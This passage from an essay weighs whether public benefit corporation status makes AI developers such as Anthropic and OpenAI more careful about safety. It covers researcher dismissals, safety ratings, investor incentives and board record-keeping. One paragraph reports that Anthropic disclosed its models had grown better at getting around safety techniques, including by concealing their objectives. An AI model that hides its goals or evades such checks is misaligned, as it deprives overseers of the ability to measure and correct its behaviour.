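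The researchers dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported hearing that the problem was the style of communication with METR, an outside organization that evaluates AI models, but said that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's statements about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

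The third test is hard to apply here because neither account identifies a product or a sum of money at stake. If the researchers are right, OpenAI weakened an outside check on its models to protect itself, but if OpenAI is right, it enforced the kind of confidentiality rules most companies have.

OpenAI's strongest legal commitment requires its directors to consider only the mission in decisions about safety and security. By the researchers' account, their dismissal was such a decision, but OpenAI describes it as ordinary discipline. The company can therefore determine which rule applies by how it describes a decision, at least until an attorney general challenges it.

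### Labs that are ordinary corporations

Google and Meta also develop advanced AI, but they are ordinary corporations. If being a PBC made a large difference, we would expect Anthropic and OpenAI to accept costs for safety that Google and Meta would refuse.

Some of the most visible safety practices are not limited to public benefit corporations. Williams and Freund count eleven other companies that have adopted safety frameworks like Anthropic's since 2023. These frameworks helped shape laws in California, New York and the European Union, which cover AI developers whatever their legal form. Ortutay notes that Google and Microsoft regularly update the public on their efforts to develop AI responsibly. The head of Google DeepMind backed the same call for a slowdown as the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI.

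Ratings of risk management also give reason for doubt. SaferAI, an independent group that grades AI developers, lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 in October 2024, moving it from "moderate" to "weak". According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, SaferAI objected that the company had replaced measurable limits with vaguer ones. SaferAI lowered the score again in October 2025, to 1.7. Anthropic was a PBC throughout, so its legal form did not prevent the decline and cannot explain it.

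The essay adds that the lower grades had no visible effect on Anthropic's valuation. It argues that investors reward safety they can see, such as a public refusal, and can't reward restraint in training that no outsider sees. This explanation may be too simple, since investors could have overlooked a single group's rating. If it is right, commercial pressure will favor the kinds of caution that bring good publicity.

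Even a rating that clearly favored the PBCs would prove little about the effect of legal form. Suppose it placed Anthropic and OpenAI above Google, Meta and xAI (xAI gave up its benefit corporation status in 2024). If legal form had no effect and the order were random, the two PBCs would take the top two places one time in ten, because there are ten ways to choose two labs from five.

The five labs also differ in ways that matter more than their charters. Anthropic's founders cared about safety before they chose a legal form. Most PBCs have nothing like Anthropic's trust or OpenAI's controlling foundation. Google and Meta earn most of their money from advertising, so they may be able to afford a delay in AI more easily than a company that sells little besides AI.

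Comparing a lab with its own past doesn't show whether being a PBC makes it more careful. Anthropic has been a PBC since it was founded, so it has no earlier period to compare. OpenAI became one in October 2025, but at the same time it accepted the mission-only rule and made its other promises to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. If OpenAI has become more careful since then, those commitments may be the reason, rather than its PBC status.

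### How AI differs from eggs and eyeglasses

Vital Farms can charge more for eggs from hens it treats well, and Warby Parker's glasses help the people who buy them see better. In both cases, customers pay for at least part of the public benefit. But the worst harms from AI would fall largely on people who had never bought anything from the company that caused them.

Those harms could also exceed the company's value. Suppose Halden, which is worth $60 billion, has a model with a one in 1,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe, and a six-month delay would remove the danger. The delay would prevent $1 billion of expected harm. But shareholders can lose no more than the $60 billion their stock is worth, so their expected loss from a catastrophe is at most $60 million. They would rather launch than give up $300 million by waiting, even though the public would be much better off with the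 delay.

Insurance could narrow this gap by making Halden pay for the risk in advance. But according to Nolan, Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the entire insurance industry might not be able to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

The public benefit is also harder to measure at an AI company than on a farm, where an inspector can count the hens. Anthropic told investors that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that this may reduce its ability to measure whether they behave as intended. A board could sincerely balance profit against safety and still be wrong about how safe its product is.

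Competition also affects whether a costly decision advances a company's mission. If Vital Farms spends more on its hens and loses some sales, the hens it still keeps are better off. But if an AI company delays a model and a less careful rival takes the lead, the public may end up in greater danger than before. Directors can rarely test whether that would happen.

The sums are also far larger. An egg producer that sells less can buy less feed, but Anthropic has committed to spending hundreds of billions of dollars on computing power and must pay whether or not it has a new model to sell. Its suppliers include Amazon and Google, which also own large stakes in the company.

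It could still afford a short delay. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion. If a 90-day delay cut a quarter's sales in half, it would lose $8.4 billion, or about 3 percent of the nearly $250 billion in cash it was set to have after its offering. A pause of several years would be harder to afford, because its computing commitments are based on continued growth.

Investors' expectations may limit safety decisions more than available cash does. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue rose 45 percent from the previous quarter, but Mowshowitz reports that the company's estimated value on prediction markets fell by about 4 percent on the news. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* calls safety central to Anthropic's brand but advises investors to watch whether stronger safeguards could slow its product releases.

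Nearly all of this evidence comes from before any AI lab went public as a PBC. Anthropic was private when it refused the Pentagon's terms, restricted Mythos and rewrote its scaling policy, and OpenAI is still private. Preparing to list for part of that time may have made Anthropic more careful about its reputation, but it did not yet have public shareholders following a daily share price.

Sharma suggests how a listed lab could prepare for such a decision. Before approving a launch, the board would ask the finance chief to estimate how a 90-day delay would affect cash, customer contracts, forecasts and executive pay. Anyone who overrode a safety pause would have to record the reasons before the release. These records would contain much of the information outsiders need to judge whether a company had given up money for its public purpose, but Delaware's PBC law does not require a board to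 keep or publish them.
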